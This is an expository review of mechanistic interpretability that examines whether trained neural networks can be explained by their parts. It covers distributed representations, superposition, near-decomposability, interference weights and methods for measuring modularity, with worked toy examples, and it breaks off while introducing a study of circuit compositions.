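# Interpreting entangled, non-modular circuits in trained neural networks

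## What it means to explain a network by its parts

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn input into output, and its developers usually do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypotheses. They hope to find small parts that people can understand in isolation and whose explanations add up to an explanation of the whole (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026).

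Explaining a network by its parts assumes that the parts have separate functions. But trained networks often have functions spread over many units, and a single unit often has many functions. Researchers disagree about how fully such networks can be explained and by what methods.

### The pieces of a network

The smallest piece is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector.

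Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Hebrew", often as a direction in activation space. Researchers also use the word for the direction itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend borrowing philosophy's distinction between content and vehicle. In this example, the Hebrew text is the content, and the direction is the vehicle that carries it.

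A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that produces a given behaviour. A well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists the subcomponents that researchers found. Some detect a repeated name, some inhibit it, and some move the remaining name to the output. The standard way to check such an explanation is ablation, in which researchers remove a unit or a direction, for example by setting it to zero, and look at what changes. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes under such interventions.

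Explaining a network by its parts is easiest when the network is modular, meaning that each part does one job and an engineer can change it without disturbing the jobs of the others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) treats a system as more mechanistically interpretable the more it keeps its functions in identifiable places.

### Distributed representation

The idea that a network need not keep each function in one place is older than the present field. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) starts with the most obvious scheme, a local representation, which uses one computing element for each entity. This scheme is attractive because the structure of the hardware mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A network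 can also mix the two schemes by keeping two kinds of knowledge in separate regions and spreading each kind over its whole region.

Hinton pointed out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that when training changes the weights to store something new about one concept, the change also affects what the network holds about concepts with similar activity patterns. This sharing lets the network generalise automatically, but it also entangles the concepts, because editing one changes similar ones. No designer chose what each hidden unit is for, and Smolensky (1988) noted that the training data doesn't specify the units' values either, because hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs.

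People use "distributed" for at least three different conditions. First, one function may be split across many units. Second, one unit may serve many functions. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and a leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. Third, a unit's contribution may depend on what other units are doing, so even an accurate description of that unit alone does not establish its role in the network.

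A function spread over many neurons, a neuron with several jobs, and dependence between units can each occur without the others. If a hundred neurons carry one function and do nothing else, the function is spread out, but an investigator can simply treat the hundred as one part. If a neuron takes part in two tasks that never arise on the same input, it has two jobs, but an investigator can still study each job alone. Dependence between units can arise with only two units and a single task.

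### Two worked examples

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to return both. Its hidden layer has two units:

h₁ = a + b  
h₂ = a − b

The output layer recovers a as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/2. With a = 3 and b = 1, the hidden units hold 4 and 2, and the outputs are correctly 3 and 1. Ablating h₁ by setting it to zero changes the outputs to 1 and −1, both wrong. Ablating h₂ instead changes them to 2 and 2, also both wrong. An investigator who works unit by unit will conclude that the two functions are entangled in the network, which is true of the units.

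But the hidden vector (h₁, h₂) equals a·(1, 1) + b·(1, −1), so the direction (1, 1) carries a and the perpendicular direction (1, −1) carries b. Removing the component along (1, 1) turns the vector (4, 2) into (1, −1). The network then outputs 0 for a and still outputs the correct value, 1, for b. A set of axes for describing a vector is called a basis, and the neurons are one of many possible bases. In the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), the network has two independent parts, although neither is a neuron and the weights are unchanged.

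Two features make the example easier to interpret. First, the layer is linear, so one can rotate its axes and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing any output, and nothing singles out the neurons as the right axes. If each neuron applied a nonlinear function to its own sum, most rotations could not be compensated for in this way. Second, the layer has as many dimensions as there are quantities to store. With more quantities than dimensions, no choice of axes could keep them all at right angles.

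The second example uses the identity

ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

A network can multiply two numbers, a and b, with two hidden units. One squares their sum, the other squares their difference, and the network subtracts the second square from the first and divides by four. Each unit can be fully described in a few words, but neither multiplies a by b, and neither does a fixed share of the multiplication. When a = 3 and b = 1, the units contribute 4 and −1, which add to 3. When a = 2 and b = 0, they contribute 1 and −1, which cancel to 0. When a = b = 1, the first unit supplies the whole answer, and when a = 1 and b = −1, the second does.

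Changing the basis, as in the first example, gives a direction in the hidden layer that carries the product, because the difference between the two squares is 4ab. This locates the answer but does not isolate a part that computes it, since getting a value along that direction still takes both squarings. The amount each unit adds to the output depends only on its own activation, because the last step is a subtraction, but whether that amount helps to make a product depends on the other unit. Where one quantity multiplies another, as happens inside attention heads, even the amount one contributes depends on the other.

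The multiplying network can still be explained in one line, but that line includes both units and how they connect. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, distinguish aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts, from mechanisms, in which how the parts are organised makes a difference. Their example is two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither can alone.

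### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the classic treatment of how much parts can interact before explaining a system by its parts stops being useful. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

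Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within a few hours, but the rooms take a few days to reach the same temperature as each other. Once each room is even, one thermometer per room is enough to predict everything that follows. The rates of heat flow between pairs of cubicles form a matrix. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large entries are in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

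We can write a similar matrix for a neural network, where each entry measures how strongly one unit affects another. Simon's distinction between strong links inside parts and weak links between them carries over well, though his short run and long run apply only loosely to a network that runs once from input to output rather than over hours and days. In the network that returns a and b, each hidden unit affects both outputs with equal strength, so no reordering of the units produces blocks. In the better basis, every off-diagonal entry is zero. Simon allowed for this, noting that a suitable "recoding" can reveal a regularity that was hard to see.

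Separable parts help an investigator mostly by reducing the amount of search. Simon illustrates the scale of this reduction with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about five hundred, because one can work on each dial alone. Someone who can check a network's units one by one has the same advantage. If units make sense only in combination, a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs to consider, and far more groups of three or four.

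Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were very rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature, because complex things evolve faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. Povich and Craver report the objection that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece, and reply that modular systems also withstand random damage better. Neither argument transfers directly to trained networks. The usual training method adjusts all the weights at once, and whether it similarly favours separate parts is an empirical question.

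Simon also worried about a selection effect. Systems that are complex without being hierarchic might "escape our observation and our understanding", which would make the world look more orderly than it is. The same worry applies to interpretability. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the strongest evidence for the field's usefulness comes from relatively well-scoped phenomena such as the name-completing circuit. These may be typical of what networks do, or they may be the cases that happened to be separable into parts.

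### Decomposition and localization

Biologists used decomposition and localization to study such systems long before anyone applied these methods to artificial networks. Decomposition identifies the tasks a system must perform to do what it does, and localization finds the components that perform them. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson trace both through the history of cell biology, genetics and neuroscience, and treat them as fallible heuristics.

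*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes how explanations of a system by its parts usually develop. Scientists begin by assigning a whole activity to one component, as Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex in 1861. They then use new evidence to split the activity into several tasks with different locations, as Carl Wernicke did for language. Later, they discover feedback between the components and arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, whose parts do different things but constantly adjust one another. For example, one model of the macaque's visual system has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all that are possible, yet neuroscientists still assign colour, shape and movement to different areas. Explaining a system by its parts is therefore possible without sealed modules, as long as the parts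 are independent enough for someone to say what each one does.

Bechtel also warns against deciding the tasks in advance. Each part of a steam engine's centrifugal governor has a job, but these are not the jobs a programmer would list if asked how to regulate the engine's speed. The squaring units also have a job, but hardly anyone asked to break multiplication into subtasks would start with squaring.

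Double dissociations found through ablation do not prove that a network has separate pathways. In a double dissociation, one injury spoils task A and spares task B, while another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have long looked for this pattern and taken it as proof of separate pathways, but Bechtel cites work in which damage to a single connectionist network produced it even though no such pathways had been built in. He thinks this happened because different regions of the network were doing different work, which is a weaker conclusion than that there were two pathways. Damage that spoils both tasks also does not prove that the tasks are inseparable, as the network that returns a and b shows.

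Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, takes a much harder line, concluding that cognitive science must give up the assumption that it can reverse-engineer complex cognitive systems. He credits Simon, Bechtel and Richardson, and the philosopher William Wimsatt with the idea of a continuum from aggregate systems, which can be fully decomposed, through nearly decomposable systems to integrated ones. He uses "integrated" more strictly than Bechtel does, for systems in which strong nonlinear interactions make the state of almost any part affect almost every other part. He argues that decomposition does not apply to these systems. Part of his case is that localization equates each sub-function with a property of one component, while in brains a function may be spread over many structures and a structure may have several functions.

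That is a good argument against expecting a one-to-one match, but it does not fully support his conclusion. In the multiplying network, no unit holds a piece of the ability to multiply, yet two units and a subtraction explain the product exactly. Without a one-to-one match, the investigator can no longer find the explanation one part at a time, as with the clicking safe. This is a serious problem in a network with billions of weights, but it is a problem of scale and search.

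### Are networks mechanisms at all?

Some philosophers doubt that mechanistic explanation fits artificial networks. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) discusses a version of this doubt based on completeness. A full mechanistic explanation should specify all the causally relevant parts. But a deep network is an abstract specification that ordinary computers simulate with matrix arithmetic, and in most cases no physical node corresponds to a neuron.

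Rabiza replies that an account that leaves out physical detail can still be a "mechanism sketch", and that the missing detail seldom matters for explaining a network's decisions. He also argues that a system can be a mechanism because of what its parts do and how they are organised, as an unbuilt Turing machine is, with its tape and reading head. He supports this with a case from OpenAI, where Cammarata and colleagues traced the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, then used what they had learned to set the weights of a blank network by hand. The handmade curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

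The replies deal well with abstractness, but entangled networks are hard to explain for other reasons. Rabiza concedes that complex networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, and that analysis may in practice stay confined to small subsystems. The curve study, for example, covered a family of ten neurons in a network of five to six million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Where decomposition fails, Rabiza points to explanations that describe the pattern of connections as a whole.

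Whether such a network counts as a mechanism is partly a matter of definition, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Povich and Craver use "mechanism" permissively, so that it includes a regular network of simple nodes even if there is no nearly decomposable structure between the single nodes and the behaviour of the whole. The label then applies easily but does not help much, because investigators want parts larger than a neuron and smaller than the network, each with a function they can state, and such a network lacks them.

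### Subsets and coarse descriptions

There are also two ways to simplify a network that is too big to take in. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a blog post, compares them to a chapter of a book and a summary of the whole book. The chapter gives the exact text of a small part, while the summary covers everything but not word for word. If the network computes a function f, studying a subset of its units tends to give f exactly on some of the inputs, and a coarse description tends to give some properties of f's output on all of them.

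The name-completing circuit in GPT-2 is an explanation by subset. Coarse descriptions include the claim that image classifiers detect edges and curves in early layers and assemble them into objects in later ones, and the division of a network into clusters whose insides nobody has yet examined. The two kinds of explanation can overlap. When researchers worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, the subset they explained was nearly everything the network did. The post's author judged that most interpretability work was of the subset kind.

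Simon's two propositions imply that studying a subset of the parts is safe if the subset behaves almost independently of the rest, and that a coarse description is safe if the parts affect one another only in aggregate. Entanglement can undermine both conditions, so switching from small circuits to broad summaries does not avoid the problem.

One response is to look for better parts. Engineers build networks from neurons, attention heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that none of these units divides a network cleanly, because neurons and heads are polysemantic and some representations appear to span several layers. The parts might instead be directions, as in the network that returns a and b, or groups of units, or pieces of the weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features researchers extract from activations do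 not form a unique decomposition, and Williams and colleagues argue that nobody should expect "One True Decomposition", since different divisions may serve different purposes. The other response is to do without parts. Researchers could describe the activity of a whole layer at once, derive the network's behaviour from its weights without referring to components, or explain the training that produced the network, which on one view is the only thing about a network that has a compact explanation. It remains to be settled whether entangled networks have better parts than their neurons and, if they do not, whether anyone can explain them without parts at all.

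## How separate functions come to share neurons and weights

The network that returns a and b doesn't need superposition, because it has a dimension for each quantity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce superposition when a network has fewer dimensions than features. They trained very small networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen, so they could check how each network stored those features.

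### Storing more features than dimensions

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx  
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The entries of WᵀW measure how strongly each feature affects the reading of every other. Perfect storage needs ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is impossible when m is smaller than n.

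Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. When the ReLU was included and features were rarely active, the trained networks kept more than m features.

For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Every diagonal entry of WᵀW is then 1 and every other entry is −0.5. The biases are zero, so if only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. If the first two features are both active with value 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third has a reading of −1, which becomes 0. The output has the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are active with value 1, every reading is zero and the input is lost.

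The alternative to the triangle is to give two features a dimension each and ignore the third. Which is better depends on how often features are active together. Suppose for simplicity that an active feature always has the value 1, and that the error is squared and summed over the three outputs. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, ignoring the third gives an average error of 0.01, and the triangle gives about 0.00015, some 66 times less. If each feature is active half the time, ignoring one gives 0.5 and the triangle gives 0.56. Overlap adds little error for sparse features (features that are usually zero) because they are seldom active together.

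Elhage and colleagues generalize this point by splitting the loss according to how many features are active at once. As the sparsity S approaches 1, the terms for zero or one active feature dominate. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference, so it adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

In larger versions of the toy model, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry was probably at least partly a quirk of the model, but were more confident that superposition itself would occur elsewhere. Some researchers now argue that the field has misdiagnosed superposition in real networks.

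### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features is easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each input, which takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produced exactly this solution. With 100 sparse features and only 40 neurons, it produced approximate solutions in which neurons served several features. Many of these neurons had one large weight from a primary feature and smaller weights from others. Nearly all of their strongest activations came from the primary feature, while their weaker ones came from a mixture of features.

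*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes an account of this sharing called feature channel coding. Each feature has a code, which is a set of neurons that all repeat the feature's computation. To compute "x₃ and x₁₁", for example, where each input is 0 or 1, every neuron in the code computes ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Codes may overlap, so a single neuron can give the wrong answer, but the set as a whole seldom does.

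In one experiment, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons was trained to detect whether at least one of eight pairs of inputs was fully switched on. The weight matrix looked like noise. But when the columns for paired inputs were placed side by side, and only neurons with positive output weights were kept, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. The code for the pair x₃ and x₁₁ was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 served four different pairs, so it responded to x₃ with x₄, which are not a pair, much as it responded to x₃ with x₁₁. But the codes for x₃ and x₄ shared only neurons 0 and 4, and neuron 3, which had a negative output weight, largely offset that false signal.

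Adler and colleagues could then recover the formula from the weights alone. They matched each input's column with the one it correlated with best, ignoring signs, and paired the two inputs. With enough training data, this almost always recovered every pair. The result is strong, but the network was very small and they knew in advance that the answer would be a set of pairs.

They also found a limit on how many codes fit. In a second set of experiments, the network had 32 inputs and j hidden neurons, and the formula had k clauses of four inputs each. About half of the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of each such neuron's 32 input weights were positive, which gives 8j positive weights. Coding a clause takes four positive weights on one neuron, so there is room for about 2j/k coding neurons per clause. Errors began to appear at about k = j, where there is room for about two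 per clause. The networks did not appear to switch to another method once codes ran out.

The 16-neuron network had only eight pairs to detect, so each pair could have had its own neuron, but in the trained network the pairs shared neurons. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because overlapping solutions far outnumber those with a separate neuron for each pair, so gradient descent, the usual training method, is more likely to find an overlapping one. Even if this explanation is wrong, the result shows that a lack of room is not the only reason neurons come to share jobs.

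When a network has fewer neurons than functions to compute, whether it computes them all depends on the penalty for errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. An earlier version of this toy model seemed to compute them in superposition, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced its advantage to a connection that bypassed the hidden layer and mixed the inputs into the target. Without that connection, a network trained with the usual squared error computed half the functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well.

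Each input in this network activates a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codes. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature every time. Replacing the trained weights with three numbers and the list of codes gave 1.13 times the original loss, whereas a network that ignores half the inputs has about 28 times the original loss. Hand-designed codes with little overlap did equally well, so the particular neurons a feature uses seem to matter very little.

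In theory, the savings can be much larger. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues (2024) construct a one-layer network that computes "A and B" for every pair of m features using only about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network spreads each answer over many neurons (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey). Trained networks may not find this construction, and in *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on the same task learned a dense circuit instead.

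A network's small size and low average error are weak evidence that separate functions share its neurons and weights. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) describes a layer with so many outputs that it gets at least one wrong on most inputs, even though the expected fraction of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹. Several mechanisms can also work with far fewer dimensions than features, so counting dimensions does not show which one a network uses.

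### Packing many circuits into one network

In a network with more than one layer, errors from one layer become inputs to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq work out the consequences in a 2025 blog post, *Circuits in Superposition 2: Now with Less Wrong Math*. They embed T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, in one network with D neurons per layer, where D is smaller than Td. At most z circuits are active on any input. They copy each circuit neuron onto several network neurons, and any two circuit neurons share at most one network neuron. To build the network's weight matrix, they place each circuit's weights on the neurons assigned to that circuit and add up the results.

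In the first layer, active circuits leak into idle ones that share neurons with them. The typical size of the leak is √(zd/D). In the second layer, the idle circuits' weights act on the leaked signal and send some of it back to the active circuits as noise. An idle circuit's activations are zero, but its weights are still in the matrix, so the noise depends on all T circuits and not only on the z in use. From layer 2 onwards, the error on an active circuit at layer l is roughly

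√((l − 1) · z · T · d²/D²)

This slow growth depends on small disturbances not affecting idle circuits, so that the ReLU outputs zero for every neuron that no active circuit is using. Without this noise suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) at every layer and soon exceed the signal, since Td is larger than D. Linsefors and Bushnaq's title refers to an earlier version of the construction, in which errors did become very large over several layers.

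Keeping the errors small limits T to roughly D²/(z²d²), again ignoring logarithmic factors. A layer of the network has D² weights and a layer of a circuit has d², so the circuits together cannot have more weights than the network. Storage is far less restricted, since the number of features a layer can store without computing on them grows exponentially with D. A network may therefore represent a very large number of features but have room for relatively few independent computations.

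Linsefors and Bushnaq also expect each circuit to use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any neuron that passes a circuit's signal also passes noise. Linsefors's early experiments support this. Her one-layer toy networks connected circuits to neurons sparsely only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. The lack of such noise may be why the one-layer network in *Compressed Computation* was dense, but it can't be the only reason, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got sparse codes from one layer without added noise, using a different loss.

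### Interference weights

An investigator with a perfect list of the features in two layers can estimate how strongly each feature in the first affects each feature in the second by multiplying together the weight matrices along the path between them. This gives one number, called a virtual weight, for each pair of features. In a transformer, these paths run through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so training cannot adjust one virtual weight without disturbing others.

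In the simple case of the triangle, the network's task is to copy each feature to itself, and the links of −0.5 between different features are by-products of the narrow middle layer. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such by-products interference weights and study them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. One definition they consider is the difference between the actual weight and the weight an uncompressed network would have. Another classifies a weight by whether removing it makes the loss worse.

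In two copies of a toy network trained from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

Separate functions can also share useful weights. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that stores two features in opposite directions along one axis and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles them, so it belongs equally to both features.

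### A one-layer language model

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained language model (*Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*). The model was a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They described its MLP with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few features at a time. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters in the model.

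They score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predicted probabilities. For a weight w that runs straight to one output token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. If s is 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in 100,000 scores 0.000045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105.

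Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For the same kind of weight, the change in loss at each position is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, with the last term included only if the target token is the correct one

If w is positive and the target token never comes next, the last term never applies and the rest is always negative, so the weight does harm whenever it has any effect.

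One such weight in the transformer is the largest virtual weight running directly from the token "IN" to an output. It points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". In the text ACETYLCHOLIN, the last token is "IN" and the right continuation is "E". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped from the top of the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

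No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. "E" ranks first overall because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The "utions" weight connects two tokens, whose identities are known, so errors in identifying features cannot explain it away. But training stopped while the loss was still falling, so a longer run might have removed some of the harmful weights.

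Large weights can help explain what a feature does. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for another feature, which responds to newlines in code, the largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, and position information arriving through attention nearly cancels them. The newline token itself has only a weak positive weight. The important weights are the strong negative ones on other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to those tokens when attention supplies a similar signal.

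Among 1,111 sampled weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

That still leaves about 50 million weights. In a larger sample of 7,765, nearly half had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is about eight million weights, more than the model has parameters. The estimate also adds up the helpfulness of weights tested one at a time, and removing many together could have different effects.

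### Reading such a network part by part

On this account, someone who studies a single neuron should expect its strongest activations to make it look more specialised than it is, because they mostly come from its primary feature. Ablating the neuron should weaken several functions and destroy few of them. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, each neuron helps to compute about eleven functions, and four to six other neurons help to compute each of those functions. The features that share a neuron may have no common theme. If anything, Elhage and colleagues' experiments suggest that they will be features that rarely occur together, since these interfere least often.

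Narrow tests will also make a network look more modular than it is. Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together get nearly perpendicular directions, even when the layer as a whole is in superposition. An investigator who uses only one kind of text may therefore find parts that look separate but interfere with each other on other text.

Even with the right features, a researcher cannot tell which connections matter from their size, because some large connections do nothing and some small ones are important. She has to check how each connection affects the output on real data, which takes a lot of computation even for a one-layer model.

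Superposition offers a more hopeful explanation, in which entanglement is a product of compression. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser one, whose parts would be separate. In Simon's terms, the network would be nearly decomposable after a suitable recoding, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find. Turner and colleagues' network did not become sparse when they rewrote it in terms of tokens and transcoder features. They suspect this is mainly because of the basis they chose, since a model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. In a better basis, nearly all the links would be useless or harmful, leaving few enough useful ones to read.

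## Measuring how modular a trained network is

To measure how modular a trained network is, researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. They can test directly whether two tasks are separate by removing the weights one task needs and checking whether the network can still perform the other. They can also look for groups of neurons with weak connections between the groups, or compare the circuits used for different tasks.

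### Masks over weights

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines a module as the set of weights a trained network needs for one subtask. The definition uses weights rather than neurons because two computations can share a neuron but reach it through different weights.

One way to measure modularity is to train a network on the full task, freeze its weights, and give each weight a switch that starts out on with probability 0.9. Only the switches are then trained, using examples of one subtask. A penalty pushes them towards off, so only the weights the subtask needs should stay on. Each switch is either on or off, because scaling a weight could change what the network computes.

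Doing this for a second subtask gives a second mask to compare with the first. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. If one mask keeps 100 weights, another keeps 300 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. Dividing the 60 shared weights by the size of the smaller mask instead gives 0.6, so most of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one. A more direct test is to invert a mask, so that it removes every weight subtask A needs, and see whether the network can still do subtask B.

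In one experiment, networks added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks had partly specialised.

In an experiment by Csordás and colleagues, networks received four numbers on separate inputs and returned a + b and c + d on separate outputs. The networks learned two adders, although one could have computed both sums. After the researchers removed the weights for a + b, a feedforward network still got c + d right 94% of the time, but got a + b right only 20% of the time. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, got c + d right 100% of the time and a + b 2% of the time.

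An engineer could change one of these adders without disturbing the other, so in that sense the network is very modular. But someone who has worked out how it adds a and b still has to work out how it adds c and d. A network that computes the same thing in several disconnected places is fractured. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis links fracture to the usual way of training networks.

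A network also failed to reuse weights when it learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. A new first layer for each task could have undone the scrambling, but the tasks shared few later weights until the network ran out of free ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring different numbers to it and send the results to different places, and in a standard network the weights that route data also transform it.

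A mask shows that some set of weights is enough for a subtask, but not that the intact network uses only those weights, because the penalty also removes any redundant copy. Researchers also have to choose the subtasks in advance, which Bechtel warned against.

### Clusters of weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, need no subtasks. They treat each neuron as a point in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. An algorithm then divides the neurons into 12 groups, trying to keep strong links inside the groups. The score is the normalized cut:

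n-cut = sum over groups of (weight of links leaving the group) / (total weight of links at its neurons)

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the average share of a group's link weight that goes to other groups. A nearly decomposable network in Simon's sense would score close to zero. Any uneven set of weights allows some clustering, so Filan and colleagues also shuffle the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and cluster the shuffled networks.

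In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and then pruned of 90% of their weights, about 74% of an average group's link weight connected it to neurons outside the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled versions. For ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the figures were 34.4% and 34.9%. Both differences are statistically reliable but small. Where training put the weights can explain little of ResNet-50's low score, because the shuffled versions score almost as low. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions.

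Learning seems to cause some of this structure. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not memorise, were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. When the set of random images was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) were more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

But a cluster of weights may not perform a function. The score is calculated without the data, and Turner and colleagues' one-layer language model had large weights that did almost nothing on real text. The score also doesn't account for the signs of the weights and depends on the basis, so it would not detect the two independent parts of the network that returns a and b.

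In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters do anything in particular. They ablated the part of each cluster in one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters than expected were unusually important, but the typical cluster often was not. In an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average cluster mattered less than random groups under all four clustering methods.

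Ablating a cluster also did not usually affect particular image classes selectively. There was better evidence that neurons in a cluster respond to related things, since one synthetic image could often excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons. Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to find groups worth studying, but acknowledge that it does not identify what a group does.

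### Overlap between circuits

*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) compares the circuits in a 58-million-parameter transformer for ten operations on strings of symbols. Among these operations, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "swap" exchanges its first and last symbols, and "reverse" puts its symbols in reverse order.

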